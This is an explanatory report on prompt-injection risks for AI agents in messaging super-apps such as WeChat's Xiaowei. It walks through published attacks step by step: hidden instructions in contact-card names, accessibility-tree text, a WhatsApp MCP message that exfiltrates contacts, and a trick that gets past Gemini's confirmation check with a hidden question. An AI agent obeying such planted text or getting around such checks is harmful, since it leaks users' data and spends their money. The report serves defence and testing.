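# Security risks of AI agents in messaging super-apps

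## Super-apps, agents and prompt injection

A super-app combines messaging with payments and third-party services. The standard example is WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent. People in China use it to talk to friends, pay bills, hail taxis and order dinner. An AI agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as sending a message or placing an order. Tencent has been testing one inside WeChat since June 2026, and its competitors are building their own.

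To be useful, an agent in a messaging app has to read text written by other people, some of whom may be hostile. A chat message, a restaurant review or a shared file can contain instructions for the agent, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its own user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the main reason a super-app with an agent is harder to secure than one without.

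Researchers have demonstrated many working prompt injections against related systems, such as email assistants and agents that browse the web. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed inside WeChat, where Tencent has so far opened its agent only to some users. It is also unclear how much criminals use the technique. In *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said it had "not yet seen significant adoption of this technique by attackers", but that was one company's view in November 2025, months before the WeChat tests began.

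### One account for everything

WeChat started as a chat app and later added voice calls, file sharing, a social feed (Moments) and, in China, a payment system. *Should We Chat?* (2023), a privacy study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, attributes the "super-app" label partly to these features and partly to WeChat's role as a platform for other companies' software. This software consists of mini-programs, which are third-party services that run inside a super-app without separate installation. They cover shopping, health, games, taxis, government services and nearly anything else an ordinary app might do. The Taipei reporter 何 (2026) wrote in *騰訊微信測試 AI 助理 Agent 瞄準 14 億用戶生活應用* that WeChat's ecosystem has millions of apps.

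A mini-program is technically similar to a website. Its developer gives WeChat a package of web files, which WeChat loads in a browser embedded in the app. WeChat also adds scripts that let the mini-program request things an ordinary web page would struggle to get, including the user's phone number and payment information. WeChat therefore sits between the outside service and the user's account and phone.

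Citizen Lab found the boundary between WeChat and its mini-programs unclear. WeChat can't pass the phone's location to a taxi mini-program unless WeChat itself has the location permission, so a user who grants it to the taxi service also grants it to WeChat. The researchers were concerned with privacy, but the finding also matters for securing agents, because a permission that appears to cover one small service may extend much further. They studied a 2022 Android version with a US phone number and made no payments, so details may differ for users in China today.

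Without an agent, the user moves between the parts of a super-app herself. She reads a friend's message, opens a restaurant's mini-program, types in her address and pays, and she sees what is happening at each step. An agent can take all these steps by itself, and the parts have little basis for rejecting its requests, since they all come from the user's account.

This also makes WeChat attractive to agent builders. Agents need "trust, identity, payments and access to real-world services", according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times' *Can WeChat become China's killer AI app?* (2026), and WeChat already has much of this. But an attacker who can steer the agent can use the same services without stealing a password or breaking the payment system.

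This could affect billions of people. In its third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), Tencent reported 1.449 billion monthly active accounts on 30 September 2026, 2% more than a year earlier. That total combines WeChat with Weixin, the version for mainland China. Meta's WhatsApp passed 3 billion monthly users in spring 2025, according to Nairametrics' *WhatsApp crosses 3 billion monthly users* (2025), and Meta told investors that more than 2 billion people were using it every day at the end of that year.

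WhatsApp has about twice as many users as WeChat, so a malicious message there has more potential recipients. An agent in WeChat can do more damage once someone has redirected it, because the app has far more services inside it. WhatsApp protects personal chats with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a chat, and not the platform's servers, read its messages. WeChat lacks this encryption, so Tencent can look for attack text on its own servers, an option that Meta gave up for personal chats on WhatsApp.

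### Built-in agents, connected agents and phone assistants

A built-in agent is one that the super-app's owner runs inside the app. WeChat's is Xiaowei, an assistant that takes requests by voice or text, searches a user's chats and calls mini-programs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent was aiming for a full release in the third quarter of 2026, but Tencent missed that target. In its November results, Tencent described a staged test that had expanded to more users and uses, with closer ties to mini-programs and WeChat's shops to encourage purchases. According to 何, some transactions in the early version took several minutes and the user often had to step in. Having to step in annoys customers but also keeps a person involved in the transaction, and Tencent has strong commercial reasons to make it unnecessary.

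A connected agent comes from outside the app. Once a user or business links it to a messaging account, it can read and write there. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves. The Straits Times reported that it became a craze in China in early 2026 and that Tencent offered services to help people install it.

Phone assistants are part of the phone's own system and read or operate the messaging app from outside. Tencent long resisted this kind of access but changed course in June 2026. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) lists Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo among the phone makers set to support the feature.

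The important difference for security is who can enforce a rule. With Xiaowei, Tencent controls the agent, the mini-program platform and the payment system, and can identify the account that sent each message. It could in principle refuse a payment if the amount came from a stranger's message. Someone who runs a connected agent has to set its limits themselves, and the messaging platform's operator may not know that software is answering instead of a person. A phone assistant that reads the screen gets an image of the conversation and has to infer from the layout who wrote what.

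Untrusted text is any text the agent reads that its user did not write, including messages, files, reviews and responses from mini-programs. Even a message from a close friend is untrusted, because the friend may have forwarded something from elsewhere or lost control of the account.

### How indirect prompt injection works

The weakness comes from how language models process text. Before each step, the software around the model builds one long sequence from the developer's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has fetched, such as the last fifty messages in a chat. The model reads this sequence and produces what should come next, which may be an answer or a command to a tool.

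Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input and train models to give the user's words more weight than fetched text. But the markers are part of the same sequence as the text they separate, and the model follows them only because it was trained to. Nothing in the model's design prevents a sentence in a restaurant review from having the same effect as a sentence from the user. OpenAI has a line of research, Instruction Hierarchy, on getting models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, but the company still described the task as a "hard, open problem".

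Suppose Lin asks her agent to order the noodles her friend Mei recommended and have them sent to her flat.

1. Earlier that day, an attacker who has taken over Mei's account sent Lin a message. It recommends a noodle dish, and a further line tells any assistant handling the order that the delivery address has changed.
2. Lin makes her request. There is nothing unusual about it, and she may have read Mei's message only in passing.
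3. The agent searches the chat for the recommendation and copies the message into the model's input, extra line included.
4. The model writes the order. If it takes the extra line as part of its task, the order has the right noodles and the wrong address.
5. The agent submits the order to the restaurant's mini-program from Lin's account. The restaurant receives a valid order from a valid customer and starts cooking.

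Lin has now paid for a stranger's dinner. The loss is trivial, but the same five steps would work for making a more expensive purchase or sending her private chats to someone else.

An agent can't just ignore everything in a message that looks like an instruction, because the user may want some of it followed. In the example, Lin wants Mei's message to affect the order, because Mei picked the dish. If the real Mei had written "get the large one, the small is tiny", a good assistant would probably take the advice. But Lin never let Mei choose the address. The line between helpful information and a hostile order therefore depends on what the user meant to delegate, and users rarely spell that out.

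Some requests leave almost every decision to the agent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to deal with the emails that arrived overnight, and one of them misleads the model into finding the user's bank statements and sending them to the attacker. In another, text in an apartment listing gets the agent to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. The user can still reject the recommendation, but learns about the bank statements only after the agent has sent them. OpenAI advises people to give agents specific tasks instead of wide latitude, but concedes that this only makes attacks harder.

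All of these attacks are indirect, because the attacker never talks to the agent. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the agent's input box. This is a risk for a shop's customer service bot, which takes requests from anyone. A personal agent is mostly at risk from the content it reads.

### The confused deputy

This kind of failure is older than language models. In computer security, a program is called a confused deputy if someone tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and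 when one user entered the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had permission to access the billing file, but that user did not. The compiler had no way to record that it was now acting for the user and should use the user's permissions. Lin's agent is in the same position. It has her authority to order and pay, but it used an address supplied by someone without that authority.

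Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to every request, so that the compiler could open the debugging file only if the user was entitled to it. This is harder to do with an agent. The compiler receives a file name through an input meant for file names, and the programmer knows who supplied it. A language model, however, combines everything it reads to produce its output. When it writes an address into an order, unless software outside the model has tracked the source, there is no record of whether the address came from Lin's profile or Mei's message.

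### How injection differs from phishing and from a software bug

OpenAI classes prompt injection as social engineering and compares it with phishing, in which a fraudulent message gets a person to hand over money or a password. Both kinds of message try to pass as something legitimate, but phishing needs a person to read the message and fall for it, whereas the target of an injection may never open the message at all. Meta (2026) told investors on its second-quarter earnings call about plans for personal agents that "can work 24/7 on your behalf". An agent that works through the night will read messages while its user is asleep, when advice to be careful with suspicious messages does little to protect the user.

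Attacks on agents can also scale further than attacks on people, because people vary in what fools them, whereas a great many users of a super-app may have the same agent running on the same model. An attacker can open an account, try different wordings on their own agent until one works, and then send that wording to everyone else. The uniformity also helps defenders, because a better model or filter, unlike an anti-phishing course, protects every user on the day of its release.

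Among software bugs, prompt injection most resembles SQL injection, an old attack on websites. The attacker types a database command into a field meant for something else, such as a name, and a carelessly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. Programmers can also usually trace a bug to a line of code that does something its author didn't intend. In the noodle order, the search, the model, the payment and the mini-program all ran as built, so there is no faulty line to correct.

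Developers can train a model to resist prompt injection and add filters around the model, but these measures reduce the chance of a successful attack without eliminating it. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. At a rate of 1%, an attacker who gets a message to 100,000 agents would succeed with about 1,000 of them.

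## Listing what the agent can read and do

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent can read and do. An agent that only summarises articles can mislead its user, while one that also reads payment records and sends messages can leak those records. Securing an agent therefore starts with listing everything it can read and do. Later checks depend on this inventory, because testers won't try attacks through a source it omits.

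### Drawing up the inventory

The list should start with the agent's sources of text and record who can add text to each one, when the agent reads it and how much it reads. "Chat messages" is too vague an entry, because only one friend can write to the agent in a one-to-one chat, while every member can in a group. The amount also matters, since the agent might read only the last fifty messages or search ten years of them.

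Other people can add text to some sources that seem to be written only by the platform. A payment record comes from the platform's own database, but it contains a name the merchant chose and may include a note from the person sending money. The agent's memory is also easy to overlook. If the agent stores a summary of a hostile message, the attacker's words can reappear in a later conversation that seems unrelated.

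The next step is to list the actions the agent can take, noting for each one whether the user can undo it and what prevents it. For example, a user can reverse a changed setting if she notices it, but she can't undo a message once a friend has read it. Some actions are easy to overlook. Opening a link sends a web address to an outside server, and that address can contain private data. Calling a mini-program gives its developer whatever details the agent puts in the request.

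Ordinary code, a confirmation step or the model's own refusal may stop an action, and these differ a lot in strength. If the agent has no function for making payments, no message can make it send one. A confirmation step, which holds an action until the user approves it, depends on the user checking what she approves. A refusal is the weakest, because attack text works by changing what the model does. All three can look the same on the screen, so a tester has to find out which one stopped the action.

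The agent's developers can get the list of functions from their code. Outsiders have to combine the company's documents with hands-on tests and should date every entry.

### What Xiaowei reads

Tencent opened its test of Xiaowei on 20 June 2026. The technology blogger 卫夕指北 tried it for a day and, in *微信6年来最大改版*, called an estimate of about one million test users plausible. 凤凰网科技's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026) reports that Tencent's public relations director gave the first official figure on 18 November: 30 million daily users. That is about 2% of WeChat's monthly accounts, and Xiaowei is still in testing.

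Users can open Xiaowei from an icon on WeChat's main screen or by swiping right. By mid-August they could also open it in 16 places, including articles, Moments, chat images and the code scanner, according to 虎嗅's *微信，静悄悄地AI化* (2026). Each of these entry points belongs in the inventory because opening the agent on a page can add that page's text to the model's input.

| Source | When Xiaowei reads it | Who can write to it |
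|---|---|---|
| User's requests | When she types or speaks | The user, or anyone holding her phone |
| Chat messages | When she selects "Ask Xiaowei" in a chat | Everyone in the chat |
| Moments | On request, such as for a digest of recent posts | Her contacts |
| Articles and videos | When she calls up Xiaowei there | Publishers |
| Files, images and web pages | When she asks for help with them | Whoever made them, often a stranger |
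| Payment records | On request | WeChat, merchants and people who send money |
| Mini-programs | While carrying out a task | Developers, and possibly their merchants and reviewers |
| A friend's Xiaowei | In a limited test, after the friend agrees | The friend, and indirectly anyone whose text that agent has read |
| Memory | In later conversations, unless she turns it off | Xiaowei, from earlier conversations |

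Xiaowei can draw inferences from a user's payment records. When 卫夕指北 asked how much he had spent on travel in the past month, it answered within five seconds that he had spent more than 4,000 yuan. He assumed this was a mistake until he found that over 3,000 yuan had gone on two new tyres. An attacker who obtained answers like this would learn much more than the user's balance. In June, however, Xiaowei couldn't search the user's entire chat history, so a great deal of private and possibly hostile text was out of its reach.

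Tencent has since added sources that Xiaowei can read. In September it was testing a feature that lets one user's Xiaowei talk to a friend's, for instance to arrange something, and report the result. According to 界面新闻's *AI助手小微偷看用户隐私？* (2026), the conversation appears only inside Xiaowei, not in the friends' ordinary chat. The friend must agree first, and each agent is supposed to consult its user on decisions, but neither user has to read every message. That same month, testers found Xiaowei in WeChat's desktop version, where it handled more files and web pages.

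### What Xiaowei does

When the test began, Tencent's customer service said Xiaowei's abilities included changing settings, sending messages, making calls, ordering food and generating images, according to 金融界's *微信AI助手“小微”灰度上线，可通过文字或语音对话操作微信原生功能* (2026). The press tests show some of what happens before each action takes effect.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply or a Moments post | Yes, before it goes out | The user has to publish a Moments post herself |
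| Send a message | Only briefly, and the recipient may already have read it | Unclear |
| Start a call | She can hang up | Unclear |
| Change a setting | Usually, if she notices | Xiaowei can change only some settings |
| Fill in an order | Yes, until she pays | The order waits on the payment page |
| Pay for an order | Depends on the merchant | The user confirms the payment |
| Transfer money | Rarely without the recipient's help | Probably the same payment confirmation |
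| Talk to a friend's Xiaowei | No, once it has disclosed something | The friend's consent, and prompts for decisions |
| Generate a small tool | Yes | The tool works only for its maker |

Payments are the best-documented case. 虎嗅 recounted that a newspaper reporter asked Xiaowei for an iced drink without sugar and picked one of its suggestions. Meituan's mini-program opened with the shop, temperature and sweetness filled in, and stopped at the payment page. Xiaowei also leaves the last tap on a Moments post to the user, even if she tells it to publish directly. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in August that the prototype could already run complex tasks and that the company had deliberately made it stop for the user at each step. An inventory should therefore treat these stops as a product decision that Tencent can reverse.

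Part of the payment barrier is enforced in code. Since 3 July, according to Tencent's change log for developers, the mini-program functions that the agent calls directly have been unable to request payments, make phone calls, choose an address or pick a file from a chat. A mini-program can still do these things, but its developer has to put them in a card or page on the user's screen. An earlier Tencent diagram of an order shows the payment request inside one of the functions that Tencent later restricted, so a reviewer who relied on the diagram alone would wrongly conclude that these functions can still request payments.

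The July change may not cover every way an agent can use a mini-program, because an agent that taps buttons on a page doesn't need the restricted functions. Tencent also offers an automatic mode, in which WeChat analyses a mini-program's existing pages, and 卫夕指北 found in June that Xiaowei operated many mini-programs by reading the screen. Xiaowei did stop before payment in the drink order, but the test can't show whether code or the model's training made it stop.

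It is less clear whether Xiaowei asks for approval before sending messages or transferring money. 界面新闻 tried requests such as wishing the user's mother a happy birthday and transferring money to a named person, and listed both as things Xiaowei can do, but didn't say whether it asked for approval before sending the message. Given the rest of the evidence, transfers probably require a final payment confirmation. Anyone assessing Xiaowei should test messages first, because an attacker could use them both to extract private data and to reach the user's contacts.

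What Xiaowei can do also depends on which companies take part. *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers* (Cheng, 2026) lists JD, Meituan, KFC China and Trip.com among the first partners, so the available services ranged from fast food to flights. The small tools Xiaowei generates are much more limited. They have no network access, payments or sharing, according to *The Five Layers of Constraint on WeChat's Xiaowei*, a blog post that draws on press tests. A malicious tool would therefore have trouble sending anything out.

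### The September 2026 privacy dispute

On 15 September a blogger claimed that Xiaowei could read deleted chat records and that users couldn't switch it off. WeChat's AI privacy trended on the social network Weibo the same day. A WeChat employee posting as 客村小蒋 said it was false that Xiaowei "directly reads chat records" or spies on everything, according to 快科技's *微信小微AI被质疑偷看隐私 微信员工回应* (2026).

According to the employee, Xiaowei can never see more than its user can, and it can't see deleted Moments posts. It suggests questions based on what the user follows, views and interacts with. It reads a chat only after the user selects "Ask Xiaowei". It then takes the specified messages from the phone and doesn't keep the originals after analysing them. Customer service told 界面新闻 that Tencent doesn't train on this text.

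The answers left some doubt about deleted chats, which the blogger had complained about, because the employee's example concerned deleted Moments posts. The general rule seems to cover both, though. The complaint about the off switch had some basis, since 虎嗅 noted that customer service had confirmed in June that users couldn't disable Xiaowei for the time being. Users can turn off its memory, however.

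The employee said Xiaowei reads messages the user specifies, but customer service said it takes recent information from the current screen. If customer service is right, an attacker only has to get a message into the chat shortly before the user asks for a summary. Although Xiaowei reads the chat from the phone, it probably produces the summary on WeChat's servers. Tencent's documentation places the model there for mini-program tasks, and an earlier version of WeChat's own model, WeLM, had 258 billion parameters, which is far too large for a phone.

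Tencent's promises mainly address the worry that the company spies on its users. A prompt injection can succeed without breaking them. The user can view the attacker's message and has asked Xiaowei to read it, and the attack may do its damage before WeChat discards the text. Although Xiaowei can see no more than its user can, that still includes everything private she can see.

### Agents in WhatsApp, Telegram and KakaoTalk

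The lists for other apps look quite different, even where the assistants seem similar. Those below show what each assistant could read and do in late 2025, and the companies often change this.

WhatsApp users can talk to Meta AI in its own chat or call it into a group by mentioning it. According to WhatsApp's help pages, Meta AI sees only the messages that people address to it or share with it. A separate feature summarises unread messages, which can come from anyone in the chat. Neither feature could pay for things across thousands of services the way a WeChat user can. Meta plans personal agents that work around the clock, and these would require a new list of what the agent can read and do.

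A business agent in WhatsApp answers customers for a shop or an airline, for example, so any customer can attempt direct injection. What the agent can read and do depends on which systems the business connects to it. A bot that only gives opening hours can do little harm, but one that looks up bookings and issues refunds has access to other customers' data and the company's money.

Telegram lets outside developers run bots. By default, a bot in a group receives mainly the commands and replies meant for it, but a bot with administrator status receives every message. Subscribers can also connect a bot to their own account and choose which chats it handles. Depending on its permissions, a connected bot can reply in the user's name, delete messages or transfer Stars, Telegram's in-app currency. Group bots and connected bots need separate rows because a connected bot has much of the account owner's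 authority.

In October 2025 Kakao, which owns South Korea's dominant messaging app, KakaoTalk, began testing an assistant called Kanana. Its model runs on the phone, which helps privacy, and follows conversations to offer reminders and suggestions unprompted. Kanana may therefore read a hostile message without any request from the user, whereas Tencent says Xiaowei waits for the user to ask.

### Connected agents and phone assistants

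Since 22 March 2026, Tencent has let users link their own OpenClaw agents to WeChat through a plug-in called ClawBot, which allows only one-to-one chat. 虎嗅 reported that the linked agent cannot access group chats or mini-programs, so Tencent keeps the most powerful functions for its own agent.

This limits what OpenClaw can take from WeChat, but not what it can do elsewhere. If the user has also given it access to her email and files, malicious instructions in an email could still steer it, even if she uses WeChat only to give it orders. The inventory for a connected agent therefore has to cover the computer it runs on and every other account it can use.

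Other tools skip the official route, so WeChat's limits on ClawBot don't restrict them. In April 2025, WeChat's security centre warned about outside programs that offered to manage chat records with AI and bypassed WeChat's protections to read them, according to the OECD's *WeChat Cracks Down on Third-Party AI Tools Accessing User Data* (2025).

Phone assistants can have even wider access. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released a phone with ByteDance's Doubao agent built into the operating system. The agent could see the screen and the content of every app, and tap as if it were the user. Sacks (2026) recounts in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that WeChat, the shopping site Taobao and the payment app Alipay blocked it within days. WeChat said the phone had triggered its high-risk security controls.

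The phone created a real security problem because banks couldn't tell the agent's taps from the user's, so they couldn't apply stricter rules to the agent. Tencent also had a commercial reason to keep a rival's agent out, and the phone's defenders saw the dispute as a fight over customers and data. Doubao wasn't the only assistant with such access. A Chinese research institute examined six phones with AI agents and found that the agents used accessibility permissions, designed for people with disabilities, to read and operate the whole screen without notifying the user. On some phones the permission stayed on after the agent had finished hailing a taxi.

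Tencent's later agreements with phone makers are much narrower. They let a phone's voice assistant send WeChat messages and start voice or video calls, and Honor had released the feature on some devices by June 2026, Chang reported. An assistant with only these two functions can't browse the user's chats, but it can still message the wrong person. If the same assistant also reads the screen some other way, its row should list that too.

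### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One of two short tests for finding the dangerous rows is the "lethal trifecta", which the programmer Simon Willison published in June 2025. An agent fails the test if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An attacker can then place instructions in the content that make the agent fetch the data and send it to the attacker. Willison advises avoiding the combination, since removing any one part prevents the theft. Sacks notes that American security experts have applied the test to OpenClaw.

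Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, builds on Willison's test. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent should have no more than two of them in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. The main difference from Willison's test is that the third property covers making changes as well as sending information out, so an agent that can delete a file or place an order has it.

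Xiaowei has the full trifecta. It can read private data in chats and payment records. It also reads untrusted text in those same chats, in Moments and in mini-programs. And it can send information out through a message or a request to a mini-program. Suppose Lin asks it to summarise her chat with Mei, whose account an attacker controls. The attacker could write a message in the chat telling Xiaowei to look up Lin's recent payments and send them to Mei. This works only if a request for a summary can lead to a payment lookup and an outgoing message, which a tester would have to check.

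Xiaowei also falls into the Rule of Two's highest category, so each task needs supervision or fewer powers. For a food order, Lin's payment confirmation provides some supervision. Summarizing a chat doesn't require sending anything, so Tencent could run that task in a separate session that can't send messages or use mini-programs. If Lin wants Xiaowei to send a message after it has read the chat, she should approve the recipient and the text.

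| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaowei | Yes | All three properties, so it needs supervision |
| WhatsApp's message summaries | No, if they can't send anything | Two |
| WhatsApp business agent with booking and refund powers | Yes | All three |
| Telegram bot in a group, default settings | Usually not, as it sees few private messages | Usually two |
| Telegram bot connected to a user's account | Yes, if it can read and reply | All three |
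| Kanana in KakaoTalk | No, if it only makes suggestions | Two |
| OpenClaw through ClawBot | Usually, because of its other tools | Usually all three |
| Doubao phone | Yes | All three |
| Phone assistant limited to WeChat messages and calls | No, if it takes only the user's commands | At most two |

The tests are useful for a first sorting, but they are too coarse to show that an agent is secure. Willison's test covers data theft. The noodle order from the previous section would be a problem even if the agent had never seen any private data, because the attacker wanted food rather than information. Meta's rule covers more kinds of harm, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things "safe". Willison objected, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

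Nearly every useful super-app agent has all three properties, so the tests don't help much in ranking them. Xiaowei and the Doubao phone get the same result, although Xiaowei stops at the payment page and the phone could operate almost any app. A birthday message and a large bank transfer both count as external actions. The inventory's columns on undoing and stopping an action are more useful for ranking agents than another yes-or-no test.

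A session is also hard to define. 卫夕指北 found that in June Xiaowei kept everything in one main conversation, and it also has a memory. Tencent ends a session for mini-program tasks after 30 minutes in the background, but that doesn't show what Xiaowei remembers elsewhere. If a hostile message the agent reads on Monday can still influence an order on Tuesday, the two tasks should count as one session.

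Scoring agents one at a time can also miss a dangerous pair. Suppose Mei's agent reads messages from strangers but can't access Lin's data, while Lin's agent can access it but talks only to trusted friends' agents. If the two agents can talk, a stranger's instructions can pass through Mei's agent to Lin's, and Lin's data can return the same way. Tencent's September test creates this kind of connection, so the inventory needs a row for the pair as well as one for each agent.

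## Tracing attacks through messages from other people

For a hostile message to do harm, it has to arrive in the user's account, the agent has to read it, the model has to treat part of it as an instruction, the agent has to call a tool, and data or money has to leave. Blocking any one of these five stages stops the attack, so it helps to know what the attacker needs at each.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | What would stop the attack |
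|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | A phone number, a shared group or a contact's account | Blocking strangers, spam filters |
| The agent reads it | A request from the user that brings the message into the model's input | Leaving out text that the task doesn't need |
| The model treats it as an instruction | Wording that seems to belong to the task | A more resistant model, filters on incoming text |
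| The agent calls a tool | A tool that can do the damage, and a way past any check on it | Removing the tool, or a confirmation step that shows the real action |
| Data or money leaves | A route to the attacker, such as a message, link or order | Limits on recipients and web addresses, payment confirmation |

An attack on an agent can usually take several routes through these stages, and a safeguard may cover only some of them. A filter that scans chat messages, for example, may miss the same words inside a contact card. The best-documented attacks involve phone assistants and connected agents, partly because researchers can install these themselves and see what reaches the model. Outsiders can observe much less of Xiaowei.

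### Strangers and contacts as senders

An attacker can easily deliver a message on an open messaging app. In one attack in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the attacker needed only the target's WhatsApp number. WeChat is more closed because two people normally have to become contacts before they can chat. But strangers can still be in the same group chat, and a friend request includes a short greeting from its sender.

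A company could go further and let its agent read messages only from the user's contacts. This would greatly reduce the volume of attacks, because someone with a list of a million phone numbers could no longer reach a million agents unless each user first accepted them as a contact.

The rule fails once an attacker takes over a friend's account. If Mei has 300 contacts, whoever controls her account can reach up to 300 agents, and all of them will accept the messages as hers. The attacker may also be able to read her old chats and learn what her friends are likely to ask their agents about. This attack can reach fewer agents than a stranger's could, but each message is probably more likely to work. It could also spread further if the message gets agents to forward it.

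The rule also lets through hostile text that a contact has forwarded without realizing it is hostile. It depends on software checking which account sent a message, but a phone assistant that reads notifications may see only the displayed name. Contact status is therefore a reasonable way to decide which messages an agent reads, but the agent shouldn't follow instructions in a message just because a contact sent it.

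### Text the agent reads but the user doesn't see

Once the message has arrived, the attacker may only have to wait, because people often ask assistants to check notifications or summarise chats. Tencent says Xiaowei acts only when the user asks. If this is true, it would give the attacker fewer chances.

A careful user might notice strange instructions in an ordinary message, but Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes an attack that hides them where she wouldn't look. The company's researchers ran OpenClaw with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model and tried to make it download and run a script from their server. The script only created an empty file, but a criminal's script could do anything that OpenClaw had permission to do on that computer.

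The researchers hid the instruction in the name on a contact card. The messaging app showed only the first part of the name, so the card looked normal. For the attack to work, the user had to share the card with OpenClaw, perhaps to ask for more details about the person's business. OpenClaw then copied the full name into the user's own message, with a punctuation mark at each end to separate the contact details from her words. The researchers had put the same punctuation inside the name, so the contact details appeared to end early and the rest of the name looked like a request from the user.

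The attack also worked with a vCard, a standard file for contact details, and with the label on a shared location. It failed with text hidden in an image. Imperva thinks this is because developers have trained models to resist hidden text in images, whereas contact cards are less familiar. But the attacker also couldn't imitate the end of a field in an image, so either difference could explain the failure.

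OpenClaw's developers responded in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate part of the input marked as untrusted. This protection still depends on the model treating the marked text as untrusted. Imperva found similar weaknesses in other assistants and pointed out that there is no standard for converting contacts and locations into text for a model. WeChat users also share contact cards and locations, so anyone testing Xiaowei should try these as well as plain messages.

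Phone agents can read text that never appears on the screen. Android keeps a structured description of each app's text and buttons, called the accessibility tree, which screen readers use to help blind people operate a phone. Many phone agents read it too, because this takes less computation and is more reliable than interpreting screenshots. An app can put text in the tree without displaying it.

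Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, tested two phone agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, on real Android phones. They gave the agents harmless tasks, such as reviewing notifications or reporting a contact's details. Text planted in the phone told the agent to open the settings, find the device's build number and include it in the answer. The researchers ran both agents with two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. These were the attack success rates for some of the hiding places:

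| Location of the planted text | MobileRun with Gemma | MobileRun with Qwen | Mobile-Use with Gemma | Mobile-Use with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Notes field of a contact | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Accessibility tree only | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| All locations tested | 82% | 54% | 75% | 15% |

The figures for single locations are rough because they come from 20 trials for MobileRun and only five for Mobile-Use. Adding screenshots, which might have helped the agent notice that some text was invisible, had mixed results. With Gemma, screenshots reduced MobileRun's overall rate from 89% to 62% in one mode but raised it from 85% to 90% in another.

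The study didn't include commercial phone assistants, so we can't infer from it how often an attack on the Doubao phone would succeed. But it shows that checking the screen for suspicious text isn't enough when the agent reads the accessibility tree.

### Getting the model to obey

At the third stage, the attacker needs wording that the model will accept as part of its task. Success depends heavily on the model. In Mobile-Use, the same attacks succeeded 75% of the time with Gemma and 15% of the time with Qwen.

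That 15% understates the problem, because the agent took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in 27.5% of trials, often without completing the attack. Opening the settings is harmless, but in a messaging app the first wrong step might be sending a private message. Testers should therefore record unauthorised steps as well as completed attacks.

Where the hostile text appears also matters. Invariant Labs, a security company, studied AI agents linked to WhatsApp through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In one experiment, it used Cursor, a coding agent, and sent a single hostile message to the user's WhatsApp account. Cursor read the message when it fetched the list of chats. When Cursor later sent a WhatsApp message for the user, it addressed the message to the attacker and included the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

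Instructions that had worked in a tool's description failed when Invariant Labs put them in a chat message. Invariant Labs suggested that models may give less weight to text returned by a tool than to the tool's description, perhaps because of their training. To make the attack work, the researchers had to imitate the end of a message record, so that their instructions seemed to come from outside the chat data. Imperva's contact card relied on the same kind of weakness.

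WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption offered no protection because a connected agent has to read decrypted messages. Meta can't scan these chats, so any filter has to run on the user's device or in the agent.

### Getting past the checks on tools

An agent that accepts the attacker's instruction still has to act on it. A confirmation step can stop the action if the user sees what she is approving, but SafeBreach and Invariant Labs both found ways to get a user's approval without her seeing what she was approving.

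SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes an attack on Google's Gemini voice assistant through phone notifications. The attacker sends the victim a message through WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that shows notifications. The attack takes effect only when the victim asks Gemini to read the notifications. People are especially likely to do this by voice when they can't hold their phone, such as while driving.

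Google had already strengthened Gemini after SafeBreach attacked it through calendar invitations. A hostile instruction could no longer make Gemini use an unrelated tool, either immediately or later when the user said "yes" or "thanks". The researcher, Or Yair, tried the delayed version repeatedly, and Gemini refused every time.

Yair inferred from further tests that a safety check was comparing the user's latest reply with Gemini's latest output. If Gemini had just asked whether to open a window and the user said "yes", the check allowed it. He therefore made Gemini ask the question in a form that the user would miss:

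1. The notification tells Gemini to include two questions in its answer.
2. One asks permission for the attacker's action. It is in a language the user doesn't speak, or in the text of a link, which Gemini displays but doesn't read aloud.
3. The other is harmless and in the user's own language, such as whether she needs anything else.
4. She answers "yes" to the question she understood.
5. The check connects her answer to the hidden question and allows the action.

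The check had the text of the conversation but no record of what the user had heard or understood. A separate approval screen that named the action would have been harder to bypass, although a driver might not look at it.

Yair used these methods to open smart windows, save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule a daily task that read the victim's recent messages. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's Google account, so an attack on the user's phone could also affect Gemini on their computer. In another demonstration, the phone joined a Zoom meeting and streamed the victim's video.

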